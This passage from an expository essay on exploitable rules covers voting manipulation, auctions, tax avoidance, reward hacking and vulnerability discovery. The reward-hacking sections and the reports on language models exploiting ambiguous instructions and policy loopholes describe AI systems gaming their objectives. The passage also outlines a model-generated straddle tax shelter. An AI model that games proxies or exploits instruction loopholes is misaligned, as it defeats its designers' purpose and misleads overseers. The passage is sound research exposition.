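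Voters also rarely know how everyone else will vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate small elections with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting (single-winner STV).

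### The median rule

Friedgut and colleagues name restricting voters' preferences and allowing payments as two well-known ways around the theorem. As an example of the first, suppose five neighbours must agree where to put a bus stop along a road. They live at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and each wants the stop as close to home as possible. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction.

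Averaging the five requests puts the stop at 4.6, but the neighbour at 9 can then ask for 10 and pull it to 4.8. Taking the median, the middle request, puts the stop at 4, and nobody can gain by lying. The neighbour at 4 already has the best possible result. Someone who lives to the right of 4 can't move the median by asking for a different point to the right of it, and asking for a point to the left can only leave the stop where it is or move it further from home. The same is true in reverse for people on the left.

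The median rule is also safe against groups who lie together. Only people who live to the right of the stop would want to move it right, and their honest requests are already on that side, so no lies they agree on can move the median further right. The argument works for any odd number of voters and any single-peaked preferences.

This rule is not a dictatorship, and it can place the stop at any point on the road. It escapes the theorem only because the voters' preferences are restricted, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that designers can't make preferences single-peaked when they are not. Suppose the neighbour at 9 has a sister at 2 and would rather have the stop there than at 4. This neighbour can move the median from 4 to 2 by asking for 1. If the designer accepts only single-peaked preferences, people with other preferences will have to misreport them.

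### Second-price auctions

Auctions use payments. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ruth, 80 to Sam and 50 to Tom, and each submits one sealed bid. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, honesty is a poor strategy, because Ruth would gain nothing by bidding 100. She does best to guess Sam's bid and bid slightly more. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Ruth wins and pays 80.

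Honest bidding is a dominant strategy here, meaning it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. To prove this, let *v* be what the painting is worth to a bidder and *h* the highest bid from anyone else.

- If *v* is greater than *h*, an honest bid wins and gains *v* − *h*. Any other winning bid costs the same *h*, and a losing bid gains nothing.
- If *v* is less than *h*, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any bid high enough to win would mean paying *h*, which is more than the painting is worth to the bidder.
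- If *v* equals *h*, every bid gains nothing.

A bidder's own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because the auction relies on substantial assumptions about what people want: every bidder prefers paying less to paying more, and losing bidders don't care who wins.

A more general result, the revelation principle, helps designers of both auctions and voting rules. Conitzer and Walsh explain that if people's strategic behaviour under one rule leads to a good outcome, another rule produces the same outcome from honest reports. The designer can then search only among rules that make honesty the best policy. In general, though, honesty is best under these rules only on average, given what people believe about one another, which is weaker than strategy-proofness.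 The principle also assumes that people can work out their best strategies. When they can't, some rules that don't make honesty the best policy do better than any that do.

### Collusion, shill bids and extra ballots

The proof for the second-price auction covers one bidder acting alone. If Ruth pays Sam to stay away, the second-highest bid falls to Tom's 50, and she and Sam can share the 30 she saves. Sam can't profit by breaking his promise as long as Ruth still bids 100, because he would have to pay 100 for a painting worth 80 to him. If winners paid their own bids, Ruth would save money by bidding just over 50, and Sam could then cheat her by bidding 60.

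The proof also assumes that the seller is honest. A seller who has seen the sealed bids can add a bid of 99 under a false name, known as a shill bid, and make Ruth pay 99 instead of 80. This doesn't work when winners pay their own bids, because a late fake bid can't change what Ruth has offered. A designer mainly worried about collusion or a dishonest seller may therefore prefer the ordinary auction, even though it rewards bidders for understating what the painting is worth to them.

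The median rule has a similar weakness. If the neighbour at 9 sends three requests under different names, the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 9, 9 and the stop moves from 4 to 7. Conitzer and Walsh report that rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once are even more limited than strategy-proof rules, and that none of them is very appealing even when preferences are single-peaked. An organiser who can check identities doesn't need such a rule.

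Whether an unexploitable rule exists depends on how much the rule must achieve across the preferences people may have, and on which actions the threat model includes. As with the trading post, the number of possible attacks isn't enough to settle the question. A voter ranking three candidates has only five false ballots, yet no rule that meets the four conditions can make all five useless in every election.

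## Laws, contracts and reward functions

Like the designer of a voting rule, legislators and people who train AI systems can't work directly from what they care about, which is often hard to observe or describe. They instead base their rules on something easier to measure that usually goes along with it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples of incentives being exploited. Without breaking any rule, some universities turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings, and a program that was supposed to race a boat drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track.

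A designer chooses a measure because, for most things people ordinarily do, a higher score means the designer's purpose is better served. An attacker searches for unusual actions that score well but do nothing for that purpose. A measure can therefore work well on everything people did before the rule existed and still fail once the rule gives them a reason to look for such actions.

### A tax shelter

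In 2017 the US Congress introduced a deduction for dividends that American companies receive from foreign subsidiaries. To limit companies' ability to bring untaxed foreign profits home free of US tax, Congress also introduced a new tax on the subsidiaries' income. But the two provisions took effect at different times, and according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine*, the telecommunications company Liberty Global exploited the gap. Its plan, "Project Soy", also relied on a rule that treats the gain from selling a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the subsidiary's "earnings and profits", roughly the income it has earned and not paid out.

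1. In three preparatory steps in 2018, the group changed corporate forms and capital structure. These steps created earnings and profits for US tax purposes without a matching foreign tax bill, as TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) explains.
2. Liberty Global sold the subsidiary before the last day of the tax year, so it no longer owned the subsidiary when the new tax would have reached those profits.
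3. It treated its gain from the sale as a dividend, which the newly created earnings and profits made possible.
4. It claimed the deduction on that dividend, which came to $2.4 billion.

Liberty Global accepted in court that the three preparatory steps did not meaningfully change its economic position, according to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026). The steps did change the quantities that determined its tax. The Treasury later issued regulations that generally deny the deduction in similar transactions, but Project Soy was already complete.

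### Incomplete contracts

Even a more careful legislature would struggle to provide for every transaction in advance. Economists have studied the same difficulty in private agreements, notably since Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 work on incomplete contracts. The parties can't foresee everything that may happen, and describing even the foreseeable cases takes time and money.

A harder problem to fix is that a court can only enforce terms it can verify. An employer may want careful work, but if no court can tell how careful someone was, the employer has to pay for hours or output, which the employee can supply without taking much care.

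Grossman and Hart therefore asked who should have the right to decide in cases the contract leaves open. A legislature faces the same choice and can leave some of those decisions to judges.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from standards, whose content a judge or official supplies after people have acted. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the details first. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

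The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often a situation arises. Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $100 per case to apply, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $2,000 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 500 cases.

The legal scholar David Weisbach argued in 1999 that tax avoidance can make a general standard against abuse cheaper than ever more detailed rules, even if each dispute over the standard is expensive. A simple rule may tax common transactions correctly and a few rare ones too lightly. Taxpayers seek out the rare ones because the tax is low, so the legislature has to correct mistakes that would hardly matter if people came across them only by accident. It adds a provision for each, and every new provision has rare cases of its own. A general standard can deal with these cases as they come up, so the legislature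 can keep its rules simple.

In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a standard of this kind to Project Soy and denied Liberty Global the deduction. Under the economic substance doctrine, which American judges developed and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from saving tax. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports that the court held the doctrine relevant at least whenever a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code to get a benefit Congress did not intend, which is nearly the definition of an exploit.

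Like the trading post's price list, the doctrine is a single condition that applies to any series of steps. Anyone can check an exchange rate against the price list immediately, but an appeal court's answer on a 2018 transaction took eight years. The complexity results assumed that checking whether an attack works is quick, which is often false in tax law. A tax code with such a standard is also no longer fully rule-based in the sense used here, because its stated rules don't settle every case. The standard lets the government respond after it has seen the attack, but it also creates uncertainty.

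That uncertainty is considerable, and the Tenth Circuit panel itself split two to one. Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that a unanimous US Tax Court, in another case, had treated the doctrine's relevance as a separate question to settle before applying its two tests. Liberty Global argued that its steps were basic business transactions to which courts had not applied the doctrine before, but Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the panel judged the steps as a whole. A company that guesses wrong may face a penalty, which was 40 per cent in this case.

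Anti-abuse doctrines also give judges discretion. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, observes that judges applying these doctrines are usually supposed to weigh several facts about the taxpayer's case without considering the statute at issue. Some consider the statute anyway, which makes their decisions inconsistent. Choi proposes turning the doctrines into presumptions about how to read a statute.

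Despite these costs, there is evidence that broad standards reduce avoidance. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name. It gives the tax authority broad power to deny the tax benefits of any transaction. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, compared firms in countries that introduced or strengthened such rules with firms elsewhere. Corporate tax avoidance fell significantly after these changes, most among firms that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. But courts can strike down such rules, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did in 2004, a year after the country introduced one (Cowx and Kerr, 2020, an early draft of the study).

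New provisions appear to bring less benefit as they accumulate. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026) reviewed the European Union's measures since 2015, including limits on interest deductions, a global minimum tax and public reporting. They conclude that these closed some routes for shifting profits abroad, but that the extra revenue looks small beside the added complexity and compliance costs. This fits Weisbach's concern about piling up detailed rules, although it doesn't show that a general standard could have replaced them.

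### Hackable reward functions

People who train AI systems by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, also write rules that stand in for a purpose. A reward function gives the system points for what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's way of choosing actions, which may involve chance, is called its policy. Designers usually can't write down the true reward, which would capture everything they want, so they use a proxy.

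Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if some π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while making the result worse. If the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, the two are equivalent, so the proxy is unhackable. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, but it is trivial because a system can't learn anything from it.

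Suppose a robot can clean a kitchen, worth 3 to its owner, and a bedroom, worth 2. The proxy gives one point for each room cleaned.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom only | 2 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

The proxy does not distinguish between the two rooms, but it never ranks any two of the four policies in the opposite order to the true reward. It is therefore unhackable for these policies, although it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

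The pair of reward functions becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen 80 per cent of the time and never cleans the bedroom. Its average true reward is 2.4 and its average proxy reward is 0.8. Always cleaning only the bedroom has a lower true reward, 2, but a higher proxy reward, 1.

Assigning different points to the two rooms won't help, because average reward is linear. If the robot cleans the kitchen with probability *x* and the bedroom with probability *y*, the true reward averages 3*x* + 2*y*, and any proxy that gives *a* points for the kitchen and *b* for the bedroom averages *ax* + *by*. For a robot that initially cleans each room half the time, raising *x* by 0.1 and lowering *y* by 0.12 increases the true reward by 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06 but reduces the original proxy by 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02.

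On a graph with axes *x* and *y*, policies with equal true reward lie along parallel straight lines, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines cross at any angle, moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. The lines coincide only if *a* and *b* are in the ratio 3 to 2. The proxy is then the true reward in different units, or its opposite if *a* and *b* are negative.

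The same argument works for larger problems. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the points for each action in each situation. The weight is how often the policy takes that action there, and later actions may count for less. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, if the set of policies includes all those that involve chance, the two reward functions in every unhackable pair are equivalent or at least one is trivial. The result also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only those that are nearly free of chance, because such sets still contain policies that can change slightly in any direction.

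These small changes are not always possible within a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem claimed that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies, for example, always lie on a line. If the true reward ranks the first policy higher, a proxy that does the same is equivalent, one that ranks the second higher is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is trivial. The visit counts of the robot's four policies form a square, so the corrected theorem applies to them.

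As with strategy-proof voting, the designer can escape the impossibility result by restricting the possibilities, in this case the policies a system can follow. But many trained systems choose actions by probability, and training adjusts the probabilities gradually, so a designer can't easily confine them to a short list of policies. Some guarantees cover only a few policies, such as the one proved in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which covers only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy.

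The theorem is also less alarming than it first looks, because hackability doesn't measure damage. In the example, a robot that gets the highest score from the proxy cleans both rooms, which is what its owner wants. The proxy does harm if, say, the robot has time for only one room and the proxy gives 1.1 points for the bedroom. The highest-scoring policy on the proxy then always cleans the bedroom, for a true reward of 2 instead of 3.

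Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. They suggest ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than a stated amount, a standard close to "nearly unexploitable". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should specify how low the true reward must fall. Skalse and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and others, in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They describe some cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so good early results don't show that a proxy is safe.

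### Language models and loopholes

Finding a tax shelter used to take expensive experts. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models could do it. They wrote out 36 known American tax strategies step by step, each of which took at least nine hours of expert work. They then gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the steps. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

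One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of an investment fund that holds a straddle, and one bet has gained $1 million while the other has lost $1 million.

1. The fund sells the losing side, and $900,000 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other investors put in more money, until the taxpayer's share is only 10 per cent.
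3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and only $100,000 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer can now claim a net loss of $800,000, although the straddle as a whole broke even. The other investors report a net gain of the same size, so the scheme works best if they pay little tax. Congress had already restricted straddles to stop people from deducting the loss while holding on to the gain. But the restriction depends on gains that the investor hasn't realised by the end of the tax year, and by then the fund has sold both sides. Project Soy exploited a year-end test in much the same way.

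The models were less reliable at recognising strategies that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. A tax adviser or tax authority using these models would still have needed experts to tell which strategies worked.

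Translating the law into computer code makes checking more reliable. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency in the US tax code without expert guidance. GPT-4o was more useful for turning the text into formal rules, which an ordinary logic program could then check. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) let simulated taxpayers try the actions that a formal version of the law allowed, and flagged the profitable ones. This exposed a loophole, and they suggest testing every new law in public. However, they found that language models did not yet translate law into code well enough.

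A legislature could use such tools to close loopholes before a law takes effect, and taxpayers could use them to find those that remain. Lawsky (2024) warns in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* that putting existing law into code could help people with little tax expertise build and defend abusive shelters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the US tax authority but published only five.

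Models also sometimes exploit loopholes in instructions. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models goals that conflicted with ambiguous instructions, in games and tax scenarios. When the ambiguity was in how words were grouped, stronger models sometimes chose the reading that suited their goal, but even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far from doing so every time. The tax results are hard to interpret because the models often assumed that the government wanted them to pay less.

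An AI system can also use a loophole while trying to follow the rules. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and found 17 gaps or ambiguities in the two written policies before looking at what any agent had done. One airline rule forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket, and another lets any customer upgrade to a better cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each attempted two tasks that depended on this question, four times per task, and only 7 of the 24 attempts matched the test's official answer. The test's maintainers later revised the tasks, allowing the workaround in one and refusing it in the other, without changing the policy. Cao recommends adding one clarifying sentence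 to the policy, which would also cover future cases.

The shop's policy had two ambiguities, but agents couldn't exploit them because the shop's software rejected the necessary actions. For example, once an agent had modified an order, the order's status changed and the software blocked further changes. The airline's software left agents to check whether customers qualified for cancellations or compensation. Cao suspects that complicated policies like the airline's are harder to enforce through software, but comparing only two businesses can't separate the effect of a complicated policy from that of permissive software.

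## Large systems with many flaws

Software can reliably enforce a policy only if it has no exploits. A short program may have none, but an operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers can't find every mistake. A large number of flaws helps the attacker for reasons unrelated to the logical form of the two tasks. Even a defender with far more money and skill may miss the one flaw that a particular attacker finds.

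### A part-time attacker and a well-funded defender

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrated this with a simple model. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. Both test the same large product, such as Windows 2000, and Anderson assumes that:

- The product has 1,000,000 bugs.
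- A tester comes across any particular bug once in 1,000,000,000 hours on average.
- Paddy, who has a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year.
- Brian, who has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, gets 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

In an hour of testing, the chance of finding any particular bug is one in a billion. With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore expects to find one bug a year, and Brian 10,000. Brian's bugs are 1 per cent of the total, so there is about a 1 per cent chance that they include the one Paddy finds.

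The figures Anderson gives for Brian, 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, don't follow from the assumptions. Brian would need about 100 million hours a year to reach them. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's conclusion. Anderson expected Brian to find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. With the corrected figures, Brian's chance of having found any given bug by then is still below 10 per cent.

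A tester who works for *T* hours misses a given bug with probability e^(−*T*/10⁹). Brian would need about 693 million hours of testing, 693,000 times as much as Paddy does, to have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug in the first year. In general, if a system has *N* equally hard bugs, finding a particular one takes *N* times as long on average as finding any one of them. With a single bug, the two sides would face the same task. Fixing the bugs Brian finds barely slows Paddy, since removing 10,000 of them only lengthens Paddy's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

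### Three ways out

Anderson considers three ways a defender might escape this problem. One is that only 1 per cent of the bugs may matter for security. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so Anderson supposes that he recruits 100 volunteers or trades information with other groups. Each bug is still as hard to find as before, so Brian still has only about a 1 per cent chance of having already found the bug they use. Anderson says this changes the game only slightly. That is true for an organised group, but an attacker working alone would now need a century on average to find a useful bug.

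A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, a new compiler might remove all the overflows. But halving the number of bugs only doubles Paddy's search to 2,000 hours. Such fixes make a large difference only if they remove nearly all the dangerous bugs, which some machine-checked proofs aim to do.

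The last way to avoid this problem is to make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to test thoroughly. Anderson's figures imply about one bug for every 35 lines of Windows 2000. Suppose that security depends only on a core of 35,000 lines with 1,000 bugs, and that both sides test nothing else. Suppose also that, because the core is a thousandth of the whole system, they come across each of its bugs a thousand times as often, or once in a million hours. If Brian did nothing, Paddy would still find about one bug a year. But in a year Brian would come across each bug ten times on average, so he has about a 96 per cent chance of finding all 1,000. If he fixes each bug as soon as he finds it, Paddy has only about a 10 per cent chance of ever finding one first.

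The small core therefore reverses the result, even though it has as many bugs per line. Anderson doubted that software companies would build one soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and the platform less attractive to developers.

The model also treats an hour of Paddy's testing as equal to an hour of Brian's. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017), Rebecca Slayton accepts that attackers have the advantage in a race to find randomly distributed flaws when there are very many of them, but argues that good organisation can offset some of that advantage. Software makers can check for common errors before release, and defenders have complete access to their own systems, while attackers' access is more limited.

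### Easy and hard flaws

Anderson's result depends heavily on the assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested how the number of discoveries grows with effort. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see which ones make it crash. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs and found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to rediscover known flaws, but each additional new flaw requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor, so the number needed grows exponentially.

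Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded times from ordinary runs by the number of machines they wanted to represent. This assumes that machines can share everything they learn without overhead, so finding new flaws would take more computing power than they estimated.

They explain the pattern by supposing that a few flaws are very easy to find and a great many are very hard to find. If all flaws were equally easy to find, as in Anderson's model, the exponential law would not hold. Brian could find twice as many flaws by testing twice as much, at least until he had found a large share of them.

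Suppose that the easiest flaw takes 1,000 hours to find on average, the next 2,000, the next 4,000, and so on without end. Paddy can expect to find one or two flaws a year, but the chance that Brian has missed any of them is about one in 7,000, compared with 63 per cent under Anderson's assumptions. If there are 1,000 flaws at each level of difficulty instead of one, the chance rises to about 13 per cent. A part-time attacker therefore does best against a system with many flaws of similar difficulty.

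Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google finds five new critical flaws by running its fuzzers on 100 times as many machines as before. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find five more. They also say that an attacker with only twice as many machines as Google would have at most about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new flaw. This looks like a slip, because five flaws per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. A figure of 0.15 per doubling would be right only if the hundredfold increase had produced a single flaw.

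The curve also describes only one tool at a time. Some practitioners who commented on the results pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the work needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a new method may easily find flaws that the defender's machines would take centuries to reach.

### How often separate people find the same flaw

Brian's 1 per cent is the chance that a defender finds a particular attacker's bug within a year. Two studies from 2017 estimated a similar probability. In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits from a private stockpile covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years before the flaw became public.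 About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

These figures don't fit together well. A steady loss of 5.7 per cent a year would give an average life of about 17 years. If the rate of loss is constant, as Ablon and Bogart's model assumes, an average life of 6.9 years means losing 13 or 14 per cent a year. Part of the difference may come from the exploits they left out when calculating the average life, including some they classed as immortal.

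*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often at least two separate parties reported the same flaw, among only those flaws that developers had rated as serious.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

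The true rates may be higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, and some projects don't record duplicate reports. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two parties found it within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. But Herr and colleagues warn that not all these discoveries were independent, because when a well-known researcher finds flaws in one part of a program, others start looking there too.

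Their data also suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If every serious Chrome flaw were equally likely to be reported again, about 6 per cent of those with a second finder would also have had a third. The actual share was about 20 per cent, although some flaws may have drawn more reports because they took longer to fix. At Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws, rediscovery was least common for the most severe flaws, at 16.9 per cent, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two levels of severity. Defenders may therefore be least likely to independently find the flaws that attackers value most.

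Rates of 10 to 20 per cent are far above Brian's 1 per cent, but attackers still keep most of the flaws they find. Even at Android's rate, an attacker who holds two flaws has about a 95 per cent chance of still having at least one to themselves after a year, if the two are independent.

### Sparse and dense flaws

The benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how many others remain. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compares a system with 6 flaws, where fixing one is real progress, with a system that has 6,000, where fixing one makes no visible difference. It calls flaws sparse if there are few and dense if there are many.

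There is some evidence that flaws can be sparse, at least in carefully maintained software. Ozment found that people were discovering flaws in the operating system OpenBSD at a falling rate, as one would expect if the flaws were running out. Ozment also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently discover the same flaws.

Researchers can estimate the total number of flaws in a system from the overlap between two people's findings, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. If two people each find 50 flaws and have 5 in common, each has found a tenth of the other's flaws, which suggests a total of about 500. But this works only if all flaws are equally easy to find. If both people find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be large even if many hard ones remain, and the estimate will be too low.

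The rate of discovery may fall even when many flaws remain. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument that the returns from testing a large system diminish quickly once the most obvious bugs are gone.

*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company AISLE, argues that the number of flaws is finite but nowhere near exhausted. Each improvement in tools exposes flaws that nobody could find before, which is why automated testing still finds new ones in the same programs after a decade. HackerOne similarly argues that flaws seemed sparse for most of the history of software security because people could find them only slowly. Both companies have a commercial interest in the search for flaws, but Böhme and Falk's results fit their account that flaws can seem sparse until better tools reveal many more.

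### Whether AI tools find the same flaws

Anderson's argument also depends on different testers finding different bugs, which may happen less when attackers and defenders use the same AI models. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He said that by April 2026 the team was receiving duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before (Willison, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now includes a warning that several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI system whose 126 reported findings included 35 duplicates, or 28 per cent, about twice the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found.

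Controlled tests show the same tendency. *PROBE* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on code containing bugs that the code's maintainers later fixed. Another model had an 87 per cent chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine runs, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding one that Luna never found. The models' findings also overlapped much more with one another's than with people's. Across 28 types of bug, a Luna run typically found about six times as large a share of another Luna run's findings as of the bugs that people had fixed. Running an AI model may therefore protect a defender better against attackers who use similar models than against those who search by hand.

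Using several models helps only a little. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents looked for flaws that code changes had introduced. The best three together found about nine in ten, and all eight found only one more flaw than the best four. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than one would expect if their mistakes were independent. Defenders and attackers who rely on these agents will miss the same flaws the agents do.

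Even the same model doesn't find the same flaws each time. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. On average, one pass found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reports with those of Snyk's conventional scanner, which gives the same results every time. When a model reported a flaw that the scanner also reported, it usually did so in all five identical runs. But of the 161 further problems that models reported, 80 appeared in only one run out of five. Some of these may be false alarms, but a defender who scans the code only once could easily miss a real flaw that an attacker's scan happens to find.

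The quality of an AI model matters more than the hours it spends testing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven AI models the same budget to search parts of Windows. The best found 116 distinct bugs, the next best 56 and the worst 4. The number of target functions each one inspected had almost no relation to the number of bugs it found. Hours of testing, the only measure of effort in Anderson's model, are therefore a poor guide to what an AI system will find.

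In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three publicly available models tried to find six flaws linked to Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model. With three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In the comparison of code-reviewing agents, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A defender with the newer model would therefore find nearly everything that an attacker with the older one could. If the attacker got the newer model first, they could choose from 58 flaws that the defender's model had missed.

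## Repairing flaws after they are found

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, but a defender who finds the same flaw first can't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. This delay favours attackers even when both sides are equally good at finding flaws.

### From discovery to installation

In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language used to write WordPress and Drupal, two popular systems for running websites. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's timeline.

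1. **Discovery.** Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August. By 21 August it had confirmed that outsiders could run their own code on Drupal and WordPress sites.
2. **Report.** Wiz wrote up the flaws and sent them privately to PHP's security team on 24 August.
3. **Triage.** Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, have to check whether a report is genuine, new and serious. PHP's team acknowledged the reports on 21 September, four weeks after receiving them.
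4. **Patch and release.** The team developed a fix and released corrected versions on 21 October. The flaws became public the same day.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who ran PHP then had to update it.

Confirming the flaws took Wiz two days, and another two months passed before users could install a fix. The finder has to write a report, the maintainers have to triage it and write a patch, and the users have to install the patch. Many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are volunteers. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* warns that companies facing too many patches may leave some uninstalled, or install them untested and find that other software no longer works.

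Lowering a rate at the trading post could never create a new profitable circle of trades, but a patch to a program can introduce a new flaw or break something that people rely on.

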